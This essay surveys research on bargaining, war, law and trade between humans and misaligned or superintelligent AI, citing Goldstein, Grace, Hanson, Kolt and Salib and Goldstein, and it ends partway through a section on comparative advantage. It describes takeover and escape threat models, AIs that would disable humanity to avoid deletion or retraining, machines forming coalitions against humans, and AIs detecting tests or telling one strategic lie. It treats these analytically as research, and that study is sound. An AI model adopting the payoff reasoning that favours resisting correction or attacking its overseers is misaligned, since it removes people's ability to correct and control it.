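*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that the ability to make credible, binding promises could also lead several AI systems to lock in incompatible demands.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A can build an agent that will fight unless A gets at least 65. Nobody can change the agent's instructions afterwards. If B sees this agent in time, B does best to accept 35. B could do the same to A with an agent that insists on 45. Each side therefore gains by committing first, without waiting to see what the other has done. If both commit at once, their demands add up to 110 and the two agents fight, although their makers would have preferred almost any deal. Greater intelligence may not help, because the side that stops deliberating and commits first has the advantage. A could instruct its agent to give way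 if B had already committed, but that would reward B for rushing to commit.

Miller and colleagues observe that an AI might change its goals to make its threats believable, as well as its promises, or to resist blackmail. A might make itself want to burn half the pot if B refuses to pay, while B might make itself incapable of paying. If neither learns of the other's change in time, A will burn half the pot.

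*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each were aligned, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the systems. Two AIs that faithfully served hostile governments, for example, would take on those governments' conflict. According to the article, developers are in a better position to act now than their systems will be later, because they could make separate systems compatible before either has committed itself to anything irreversible.

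### Whether AI and humanity would go to war

Simon Goldstein, who helped build the model of lag, attack and defence, thinks bargaining is especially likely to fail between AI systems and people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he considers AI systems with goals of their own and roughly human-level power. He thinks the bargaining model no longer applies if one side is vastly stronger, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting. His argument therefore concerns the period before AI systems become far more powerful than humanity.

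He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. A score on a test of AI abilities can't be converted into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war between people and machines to learn from. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently. People who see AI only as a tool might put their own chance of winning at 100% and not realise there is anyone to bargain with.

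Goldstein also expects large power shifts, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, gain some abilities suddenly, and may speed up their own development. He considers sudden jumps the most dangerous, since two sides can adjust a deal step by step when power shifts gradually. The obvious compromises would themselves shift power. If people let a system improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger, and if it accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker.

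His most original point is about how wars stay limited. He uses a game with the following payoffs, where A's result comes first:

| | B limits the war | B wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **A wages total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations using focal points, lines that both sides recognise without discussion, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Goldstein thinks many of these would be missing between people and AIs. An AI population might have no civilians, cities or land, so people could not spare its civilians in exchange for their own safety. Its data centres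 might stand inside human cities, and biological weapons that could kill millions of people would not harm it.

Fearon is sceptical about problems of this type because, he says, two states that would each hold back as long as the other did should be able to solve the problem by talking. With Goldstein's numbers, though, a promise of restraint would be weak evidence that a side meant to hold back. A side planning total war would make the same promise, since it gets 0.3 if its enemy holds back and 0.1 if it doesn't. The two sides could still agree on artificial lines. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published price list, which might match each human city with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the city were destroyed.

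Goldstein also proposes better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. Some of these proposals conflict. A territory would give an AI population something to lose, but also a base, which could cause the kind of power shift he wants to prevent. He does not estimate how likely a war is, and his case rests on analogies with wars between states.

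Two superintelligences should have less trouble finding focal points. Both would probably have data centres, power plants and copies of themselves, so each could answer an attack in kind. They would still face the commitment problems, and their abilities might change even faster.

### Whether training in isolation prevents cooperation

A superintelligence would also need to be able to find good arrangements with others. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that current methods would produce this ability. They call these methods solipsistic because developers mostly train and test a system against a world that does not react to it or change as it improves.

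Once an AI system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco on which rival booking systems reserve tables that nobody will use, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system works as intended. Greater capability could make matters worse, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to change that behaviour.

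Trivedi and colleagues reject the objection that a superintelligence would simply predict how others will adapt. They argue that its arrival would create situations with no precedent in its data, that others would react to its predictions, and that there would be too many possible combinations to model. They add that even if the predictions were right, open societies would not accept a solution that nobody had a chance to contest.

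The argument is stronger as a criticism of training methods than as a forecast about superintelligence. A superintelligence would presumably negotiate better than people however it was trained, and it could learn from others' reactions after its release. The point about legitimacy matters only while the society can still refuse. Trivedi and colleagues also use "cooperation" to mean more than keeping a bargain. They mean the process by which a whole society arrives at good arrangements and avoids bad ones.

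A bargain between rivals can harm people outside it. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing programs avoided a price war by learning, without explicitly communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level. In a real market, customers would have paid those higher prices.

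## Whether law could bind beings far stronger than most citizens

Customers can sue a cartel that overcharges them, even though each firm in it is far richer than any one customer. Firms that lose usually pay, because the state is stronger than they are. Political philosophers have long asked why the strong would obey a law that protects the weak, and whether people could count on similar protection against superintelligences is a new version of that question.

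### Equality as the ground of law

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes derived the need for law from equality. People differ in strength, he wrote, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, because practical wisdom comes from experience, which everyone acquires at the same rate. Nobody can feel safe for long, so everyone has a reason to give up the freedom to take whatever they can, if others do the same. Promises alone will not hold such an agreement together, so people need a common power they all fear.

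A superintelligence might not be vulnerable in this way. An enemy can stab the strongest man in his sleep, but a program with copies on several continents does not sleep and has no single body. It could also gain centuries of experience in a year. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable intellects, and that much in those theories depends on this assumption.

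In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought compassion would require us "to give gentle usage to these creatures", but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing we wanted. In his view, people follow rules of property because the rules are useful to them. The strong gain nothing by following those rules with creatures that cannot fight back, so only compassion would restrain the strong.

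If people were the weak creatures, they would depend on the compassion of a superintelligence, which may have none. Compassion is not very reliable even among humans. Hume observed that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to see Native Americans as such creatures, and that they threw off the restraints of humanity along with those of justice. His other example is more hopeful. Men in every country were strong enough, if united, to deny women property, but women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society, which Hume credited to their charm and powers of persuasion. Whatever the reason, the strong did not all act together, and many of them had ties to the weak.

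In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2023) thinks people and machines could be closer to equals, at least for a time, with each side vulnerable to the other. The machine might then try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Efforts to control it could make people look more threatening and so cause the catastrophe that control was meant to prevent. Totschnig treats superintelligence as a political problem of establishing peaceful coexistence, while most writers treat it as a technical problem of control.

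Hobbes's remedy for this kind of situation requires a third power that both sides fear, but no power stands above both humanity and the machines. The equality between them might also be brief. A machine that expected to become invulnerable could agree to coexist while it waited. If people had given up control in return, the machine would have much less reason to keep the agreement.

### Choosing a country to retire in

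The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could protect people even from vastly more capable machines, and that the usual worry about machines' values is misplaced. He asked his students what kind of robots they would like in future, and most wanted weak ones: short, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson compares choosing robots to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would want a place with work, cheap goods and little danger of robbery or murder. They would hardly look for a nation of stupid and sickly people, or pick one by its answers to a survey of values.

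A person choosing a country to retire in needs their savings to be safe there, but has less need for anyone to want their skills. Hanson expects people to be in this position once machines can do everything better. They would live on income from property, and could live comfortably in a world that had become very strange to them, as long as the machines used the same laws to keep peace among themselves and with people.

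Chalmers argued that a powerful system that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence would probably not let humans survive in the long run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies that the same reasoning would make us fear every foreigner. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, who looked and talked like them. Trade, contracts, treaties and law have since let strangers live in peace without sharing values. These methods depend much more on binding commitments and monitoring than on sympathy, but they do require each side to know what behaviour to expect from the other and to speak a language the other can translate.

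Hanson admits that machines could still wage war or steal, and that rich machines could outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. He adds that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to pay for their keep. But horses had no savings, and the retirement argument depends on people having savings and on the law protecting them.

Retirees have protections that humans might lack among machines. Their neighbours expect to be old one day and do not want to lose everything then. Many retirees also have children who would defend them. When the Nazi government murdered people with disabilities, some of the protest came from the victims' families. A machine does not expect to become human. An upload might remember being human, which could help, but it would not expect to become human again.

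Carlsmith's more general objection is that Hanson too readily assumes legal and social incentives would still protect people from murder or violent disempowerment once AI systems held most of the hard power.

### A majority that sides with the victim

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, offers an answer to that objection. She had doubted Hanson's claim herself, because she assumed that laws would protect people only while machines were about as weak as people are. She partly changed her mind after working out what law does:

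1. Suppose no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and there is no law. The strongest coalition takes what it wants from everyone else.
2. The constant fighting leaves the group as a whole worse off, but whoever is on top at the moment gains from the next theft, so the fighting continues.
3. A very large group can end this if its members commit themselves in advance to taking the victim's side in every smaller conflict.
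4. A thief then has to face the whole of this group, however weak the victim is.

The group needs to hold most of the power, but its members may be a small minority of the population. Billions of powerless people could be safe if enough of the strong kept the commitment. This would change the situation Hume described, because a machine that robbed a human would have to fear the resentment of other machines.

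Grace uses "law" to mean only this arrangement. If a parliament made it legal to steal from one ethnic group, she would count that as an attempt to break the law by forming a new coalition. She asks what would keep a majority of machines from forming such a coalition against humans.

One obstacle is that plotters have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting them. Recruits have reason to report the plot, because the existing majority punishes traitors and may punish those who knew and kept quiet. Suppose, for illustration, that 101 equally strong machines hold almost all the power. A plotter needs 50 recruits to make a majority of 51. If each recruit independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, it stays secret with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With only five machines, the plotter needs two recruits, and the probability rises to about 90%.

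| Recruits needed | Chance that each reports | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95% |

Grace concludes that a wide gap in power between machines and people is not dangerous in itself. Law is weak when a few agents hold most of the power, but it may be about as strong among many powerful machines as among many humans, provided the machines are separate agents. If the 101 machines were copies with a single goal, they would amount to one agent that already had a majority. Machines that could read one another's code might also learn who would report a plot before they approached anyone, but machines opposed to the plot could find the plotters the same way.

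The second obstacle is the precedent that robbing a minority would set. Once a majority has shown that this can be done, everyone should think it more likely that others would join a similar attempt, and some members of the first majority will be in the next minority. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, imagines machines reasoning "first they came for the humans", after the poem by the German pastor Martin Niemöller. Niemöller had supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including some in his own congregation.

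If people own little, the precedent set by robbing them can deter a machine even if it adds only a small risk. Suppose a machine has property worth 100 and would get another 1 as its share of everything humans own. If joining the theft increases its chance of later losing everything by *x*, it can expect to end up with 101 × (1 − *x*), which is less than 100 when *x* is more than about 1%. It would take a larger risk to deter a machine that also expected to profit from later thefts.

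Neither obstacle depends on human nature, but Grace thinks some of what protects human minorities may depend on it. Most people would not rob left-handed people even if they could get away with it, so their safety is poor evidence for the power of law. The treatment of criminals, hated minorities and unpopular foreigners is better evidence, because many people would not mind robbing them. Grace thinks even these groups usually do much better than they would without law, though she admits she has not studied this closely. Conformity may also help preserve the law, but if enough people changed sides, conformity would bring the rest over faster.

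Her main warning is about a clear line between humans and machines. Recruits report a plot because they expect most of the power to stay on the side of the law. If the plot is "all machines against all humans", each machine can easily guess which side the others will take, and reporting starts to look dangerous. In the last row of the table, there are still 50 recruits, but each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, and the plot stays secret 95% of the time. Machines that could all guess the outcome might not need to plot, since each could act when the others did.

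A clear line between humans and machines also weakens the precedent that robbing humans would set, because the machines may regard it as a special case with an obvious stopping point. European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants for generations while their courts kept enforcing the settlers' claims against each other, although in Niemöller's account persecution spread from one group to the next. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer among a great variety of machines and mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendships across the boundary, and that putting humans and machines under separate laws from the start would be a terrible mistake. Hanson similarly wants the two to live intermingled, so that alliances based on shared interests include both, and to use the same institutions for disputes within each group and between them.

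### A city where mice make the decisions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to draw this line. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that there would be a society of machines, since one might dominate the others or several might merge. But even if there were many and they wanted a law to protect property, two of them could agree on what belongs to each without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. If one then robbed a human, the other need not think it a thief, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he would steal from his neighbour. The machines may also have better evidence of each other's honesty, because they could inspect each other's minds.

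Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a city whose law lets mice make every important decision by running across a board with options written on it. The mice also own most of the property, which the human residents must use for the mice's benefit. Nobody can say when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but it is fairly safe to predict that the humans would eventually hold nearly all the power, whatever the law originally said.

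Hanson's side can answer that mice never took part in the law that was supposed to protect them. Mice cannot sign a contract, testify or understand a threat, so they fail even Hanson's modest test of knowing what behaviour to expect. People could do all these things, though Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they might do them so slowly that a superintelligence would find them little better than statues. Machines would also start out inside human law, with contracts and property that depended on it. To exclude people, most of the machines would have to leave a working system for a new one at the same time, while firms and governments with an interest in the old system tried to stop them.

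The two sides also disagree about whether machines would see themselves as a group. One reader of Carlsmith's essay commented that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a class. AI systems might likewise quarrel over things unrelated to who is human. Another commenter replied that if the machines don't care about people, the result for people could be much the same even if the machines never unite. The dodo's extinction supports this reply, since people never formed a coalition against the bird.

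The mouse city also differs from Hanson's retirement because the mice own most of the city, while a retiree owns a small part of a country. This changes the calculation about precedent. Suppose people own 90% of everything, and a machine with property worth 10 could gain 90 by joining in a theft. Only a greater than 90% chance of losing everything later would deter it. People own nearly everything today, so Hanson's argument is stronger for a distant future in which machines have created most of the wealth than for the years before that, when taking human property would be their quickest way to get rich.

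### Setting the machines on one another

Even if the machines wanted a common law, somebody would have to catch the ones that broke it, and human police could not keep up. David Brin, a science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, complains in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023) that most experts picture AI systems as corporate slaves, an ever-expanding blob, or a single machine that rules everything. He says all three lead to disaster, and sets out an alternative in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*.

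He argues that people have only ever restrained kings, thieves and feudal lords by dividing power among rivals and letting them hold each other to account, and that even this has never worked perfectly. Opposing lawyers do it in court, and competing firms do it in a market. Machines could do the same to each other at their own speed, and the method might still work after they had far outpaced human regulators.

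Rivals can hold a machine to account only if they can tell which machine did what. Brin therefore wants every highly capable AI system to have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a core record of its identity kept in one particular piece of hardware. The rest of the system could run anywhere. Customers and other machines would check a system's kernel before dealing with it, and would refuse to deal with any system that had none. Machines that exposed wrongdoing would get rewards such as more memory or processing power. A machine that lost its kernel after a trial would have to find another host that the public trusted, or operate as an outlaw. Less capable systems would need a more capable one to vouch for them.

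One advantage of the scheme is that refusing to deal with a machine requires no new law or international agreement. But refusal hurts only a machine that still needs to deal with others. A registered machine might also run unregistered copies elsewhere, and its rivals would have to discover them. Brin wants the machines to be roughly equal in strength, but the scheme can't guarantee that. If a few became much stronger than the rest, they might do better by protecting each other than by exposing each other.

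Somebody must also decide whether an accusation is true, particularly when accusers earn rewards. Brin does not specify the court procedure. Suppose two machines agree about everything that people can check within three months, but disagree about what a new device will do in five years. People could compare the machines' past records, since most claims can be checked eventually. Comparing records works well against a machine that lies often, but badly against one that has been accurate for years so that people will believe a single important lie.

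### What acting as a citizen would require

In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls this a publicity stunt and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. He says the law might treat something as a person because it is convenient, as with companies, which can own property and pay damages, or because the being deserves it. He thinks neither reason is yet strong enough for AI.

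Before a machine could be a citizen, it would have to be possible to count it as an individual. Brin reports an argument by the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf that it would make no sense to give a vote to a system tightly controlled by a bank or a government, or to one machine that controls everything. Bostrom and Shulman warned that copying would also undermine voting, so Brin's registered individuals would have to be limited in number as well as separate.

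To be bound by law, a superintelligent being would need something to lose. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that ordering a robot to pay damages is pointless if it owns nothing, and that its manufacturer could use the robot to avoid liability. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, which would at least give courts something to take away.

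Even a machine with property might not respond to punishment as a human does. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists sanctions a state might use, such as confiscating a system's assets, banning it from certain activities, changing its program or destroying it. Kolt sees three problems with these. Developers may not want to build systems that can be punished, because they would lose money if the punishment were carried out. People may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are. And the threat of punishment may not deter the system, since its motives could be quite unlike those of a person or a company.

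Kolt contrasts two views of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a healthy legal system take an "internal point of view", judging their own and other people's conduct by its rules. A machine that took this view would obey even when nobody was watching, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines the alternative, an AI system given all the world's laws and financial data and the goal of making as much money as it legally can. He thinks it would probably find loopholes that no human would ever notice.

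Hart's kind of citizen would solve much of the enforcement problem, but nobody knows how to build one reliably or how to recognise one. Kolt points out that present systems often detect tests and behave differently during them. A superintelligence could obey every law that people could check and secretly break others. Wanting to obey the law is also a value. If law can protect people only after they give machines that value, Hanson's plan to rely on shared law depends on some success in giving machines values, though perhaps less than making them share all of ours would require. Grace's majority is meant to work without that success.

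### When machines write the law

So far, people have written the law and machines have either obeyed or broken it. Kolt expects AI systems also to use the law, for example by signing contracts and going to court, and increasingly to make and enforce it. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to help draft national legislation. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

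A system that helps write the rules for its own conduct has a conflict of interest. For example, it might loosen the rules on online payments because it makes such payments itself. Kolt finds an early and fairly open example in the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. The company lists several Claude models among the document's authors and says they often supplied the first draft. Anthropic invited them to do this, so the case is very different from a machine secretly changing the law in its own favour, but it shows that people may hand over this role voluntarily.

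Machines could also follow every legal procedure and still leave people with a legal system they could not use. They might change the rules faster than anyone could learn them, write judgments in terms no human understood, or demand precautions no human could take. Kolt argues that rules that adapted to each case in real time would not really be law, because law has to be general and public. If machines also detected and punished every minor offence, people could no longer resist an unjust law through civil disobedience, and might be punished before they could challenge it in court.

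Kolt also expects a few underlying models to do most of this work. The system that drafts a statute and the one that applies it in court might be versions of the same model, with the same biases and mistakes. This is a problem for Grace's mechanism too, because a hundred legal and police agents built on two models might respond to a plot like two agents. The chance that one of them would report it could be much lower than if all hundred were independent.

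Kolt's proposals include using AI systems to check whether other AI systems obey the law, and requiring developers to put legal compliance into the documents that shape their models' behaviour. Anthropic's document of January 2026 did not include legal compliance among the absolute limits on Claude's conduct. Kolt doubts that existing law would be enough even if machines followed it faithfully, because lawmakers did not have such beings in mind. Billions of quick decisions might each be legal and harmless but do great damage together. He compares the problem to the history of companies, which gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest.

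People might lose nearly everything even if every machine obeyed the law. Superintelligences could persuade them to sign bad contracts, outbid them for land and lobby for rules that favoured machines. The enclosure of common land in England is a partial precedent. Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned shared fields and pastures into private property, and many villagers lost rights their families had depended on for generations. Defenders of enclosure argue that it made farming more productive and helped bring about the industrial growth that eventually raised living standards for every class. But the villagers' descendants could still sell their labour because the growing factories needed workers, and people living alongside superintelligences might not have that option.

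## Whether trade and legal rights would give the strong a reason to spare the weak

The factory owners who hired England's displaced villagers had a reason to keep them alive even if they didn't care about them. Some lawyers and economists think the same reason could restrain a misaligned AI, as long as it can trade with people and the law protects what each side earns.

### Why both sides would attack

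Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the case for legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). They consider an AI system that has its own goals, plans strategically and is very roughly as capable as people. Today it would be the property of the company that built it. Suppose its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, while a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company would want to delete or retrain the old system, and the police and courts would back the company. The system could foresee this, and it might be safe only if it disabled everyone who would help the company, which could mean all of humanity.

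An attack in their model is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining an AI counts as one. The AI's result comes first in each cell:

| | Humans hold back | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1,000. Only the order of the numbers matters, and it reflects the assumptions that a winner takes what the loser had, that fighting destroys resources, that striking is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

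Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose from a fine.

### Why a bare right not to be harmed would fail

Suppose the law instead gave the AI a right not to be deleted or retrained without good reason. Its owner could still make it work almost entirely for human purposes, so the human alternative to holding back is now exploitation. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

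| | Humans hold back | Humans exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI obeys** | 3,000, 3,000 | 1,500, 3,500 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Whatever the AI does, humans do better by exploiting it. An AI that expects this gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. The result is peace, but people would be in more danger if they became kinder, because the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them if they left it alone.

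This peace is also fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so the two sides must have more than 4,000 to share. In the original game, humans who attack a peaceful AI get 5,000, and they can give up 1,500 of that. If an attack brought them slightly less, only 3,999, no version of the right could satisfy both sides.

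Even where a right is valuable enough to make peace the AI's better choice, the AI would have reason to doubt that the right would last. Everything the right gives the AI is taken from people, so they would be tempted to revoke the right, especially if the AI was getting stronger and this was their last chance to defeat it.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm under tort law. Unlike a right that only protects its holder, these rights can benefit both sides.

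Without a court, a buyer or seller who has already received the goods or money does best by giving nothing in return. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade and neither gains. A court that penalizes cheating solves this. In the model, each completed exchange is then worth 3 to each side.

The two sides could not enforce a contract not to fight, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. But courts could enforce small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, use the time for its own goals, and then make another deal. It would need property rights so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and tort rights so that people couldn't get its work for nothing by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders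 could not recover money from a merchant in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones.

After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get by attacking. The game becomes:

| | Humans trade | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI trades** | More than 5,000 each | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This calculation gives an exchange in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but adding exchanges is not enough if they come one after another. If each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. The result therefore depends on how much the two sides gain from trade in each period.

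Suppose that each side keeps the 3,000 it gets from peace and also gains *g* from trade in every period, and that δ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. Holding back is better than attacking a peaceful opponent when

3,000 + *g*/(1 − δ) > 5,000

With δ at 0.95, *g* must be more than 100 per period, which takes 34 exchanges worth 3 each. With δ at 0.999, *g* only has to be more than 2. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so 34 per period would be easy to reach if people had that much to sell.

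For trade to continue, the AI would also have to keep buying from humans. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a game in which two people and an AI pass around a single unit of money. The first person gets 100 from buying the AI's services and only 5 from buying the second person's. But the AI gets 1,000 each time it buys from itself, so once it has the money, it never spends it on humans. The first person can either get 100 once from the AI or get 5 every other turn forever by trading with the second person. Trading with the second person is better for anyone who values a benefit next turn at least about 97.5% as much as the same benefit now.

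Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other in the past. In an experiment they also cite, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, the two sides had similar abilities, and neither could have replaced the other with machines.

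### Why the two sides would still need to trust each other

Even when trade is possible, an AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, and the same is true for humans. So the new game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Each side should trade only if it is confident enough that the other will.

How confident it needs to be depends on what trade is worth. Let *V* be each side's total gain if both trade, and *q* the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is then worth *qV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better when

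*q* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

| Value of lasting trade | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

At 1,667 exchanges, where cooperation only just becomes worthwhile, an AI with even a 1% doubt about human intentions would still do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein think cooperation would be rational because they expect the gains from it to be far larger than 5,000. If the gains are modest, suspicion could easily cause a war that neither side wants. If trade is worth less to the AI than attacking a peaceful humanity, trust does not help. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches this result with a similar game, in which conflict is the only equilibrium once confrontation is at least as good for the AI as peace.

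Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could earn an AI's trust by granting these rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous. People could take everything such systems produce without paying, so choosing to pay, at a cost to themselves, would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that humans have. A right to improve itself could let an AI suddenly become much stronger, and a right to copy itself could produce an enormous population that acts together. Privacy would make it harder for people to judge an AI's strength, which makes war more likely. They would also forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, and might require them to report what they use their computing power for. They would base penalties on how much an offence helped the AI escape control, since the offence itself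 might do no immediate harm.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger protection. An AI would own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. These rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. That would give an AI less reason to fear people, but courts could not seize its most valuable possessions.

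### Four restraints on a much stronger thief

The economist Henry Thompson drops the assumption that the AI is only about as powerful as people. His paper *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, revised in June 2026, models a superintelligence that does not care about human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc to make them, and humans own the zinc. Thompson works through four cases, and people's position gets worse in each.

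In the first case, a government can still punish the superintelligence. The superintelligence gains more by stealing the zinc than by buying it, unless it is caught and punished, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment. People will punish it only if they lose less by doing so than they lost to the theft, so even a working government may leave small thefts unpunished.

In the second case, the superintelligence is too strong for any government to punish, but it has rivals that would steal less. If it takes everything, people move their production to a rival's territory. It may therefore do better by "skimming", or taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the period when it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later period after people have fled, and *T* what it gets in every period by skimming. It skims when

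*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

If stealing yields 10 (*S*), skimming yields 6 (*T*) and collecting what is left after people flee yields 2 (*s*), the superintelligence skims as long as it gives the next period at least half the weight of this one. Thompson assumes that all three yield more than honest trade, so the superintelligence never trades.

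In the third case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has a stake in what the territory produces. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so a patient ruler taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. The condition is the same as before, except that *s* is now low because people have stopped producing. The ruler might bind itself to a fixed tax, since people will work harder if they know they can keep the rest.

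Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against some safety researchers' proposal to build AI systems that care only about the near future. Such systems might be less inclined to seek power, but one that had power anyway would have no reason to leave people anything.

In the fourth case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take what people have, so it has no stake in their future output. People can respond by producing only what they need to survive, because zinc they haven't produced can't be stolen. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's study of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It does so when β, the weight it gives to later delivery, is at least *I*/*E*, where *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and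 *E* is the value of the zinc it would buy. If *E* is 6 and *I* is 3, a weight of one half is enough. If β is lower than *I*/*E*, the superintelligence ignores people, and they stay poor.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot escape to a rival, and the superintelligence cares too little about the future.

Some outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe are still grim. He accepts that the third case also describes slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education whenever these raised output, and avoid cruelty that lowered it. People would survive, but a being that owns them does not tolerate them in any ordinary sense. The fourth case works only if the superintelligence can't force people to produce zinc, and it is hard to see what would stop a being that no government can resist.

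His three conditions also leave out the possibility that the superintelligence could do better without people. After a theft, *s* is low because nobody else can produce as much zinc. But suppose the superintelligence could replace the miners with machines and get 8 in every later period instead of 2. It would then tax people only if δ were at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 8) = 2, which is impossible because δ is less than 1. Patience would now endanger people instead of protecting them, because a patient superintelligence cares more about the extra zinc it would get in later periods.

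Thompson argues in a footnote that a superintelligence would still want human labour because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein rely on the same idea.

### When land is worth more without the worker

A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less to do it than someone else would, even if the other person does it better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but her half hour is worth $500, so she saves money by hiring Betty.

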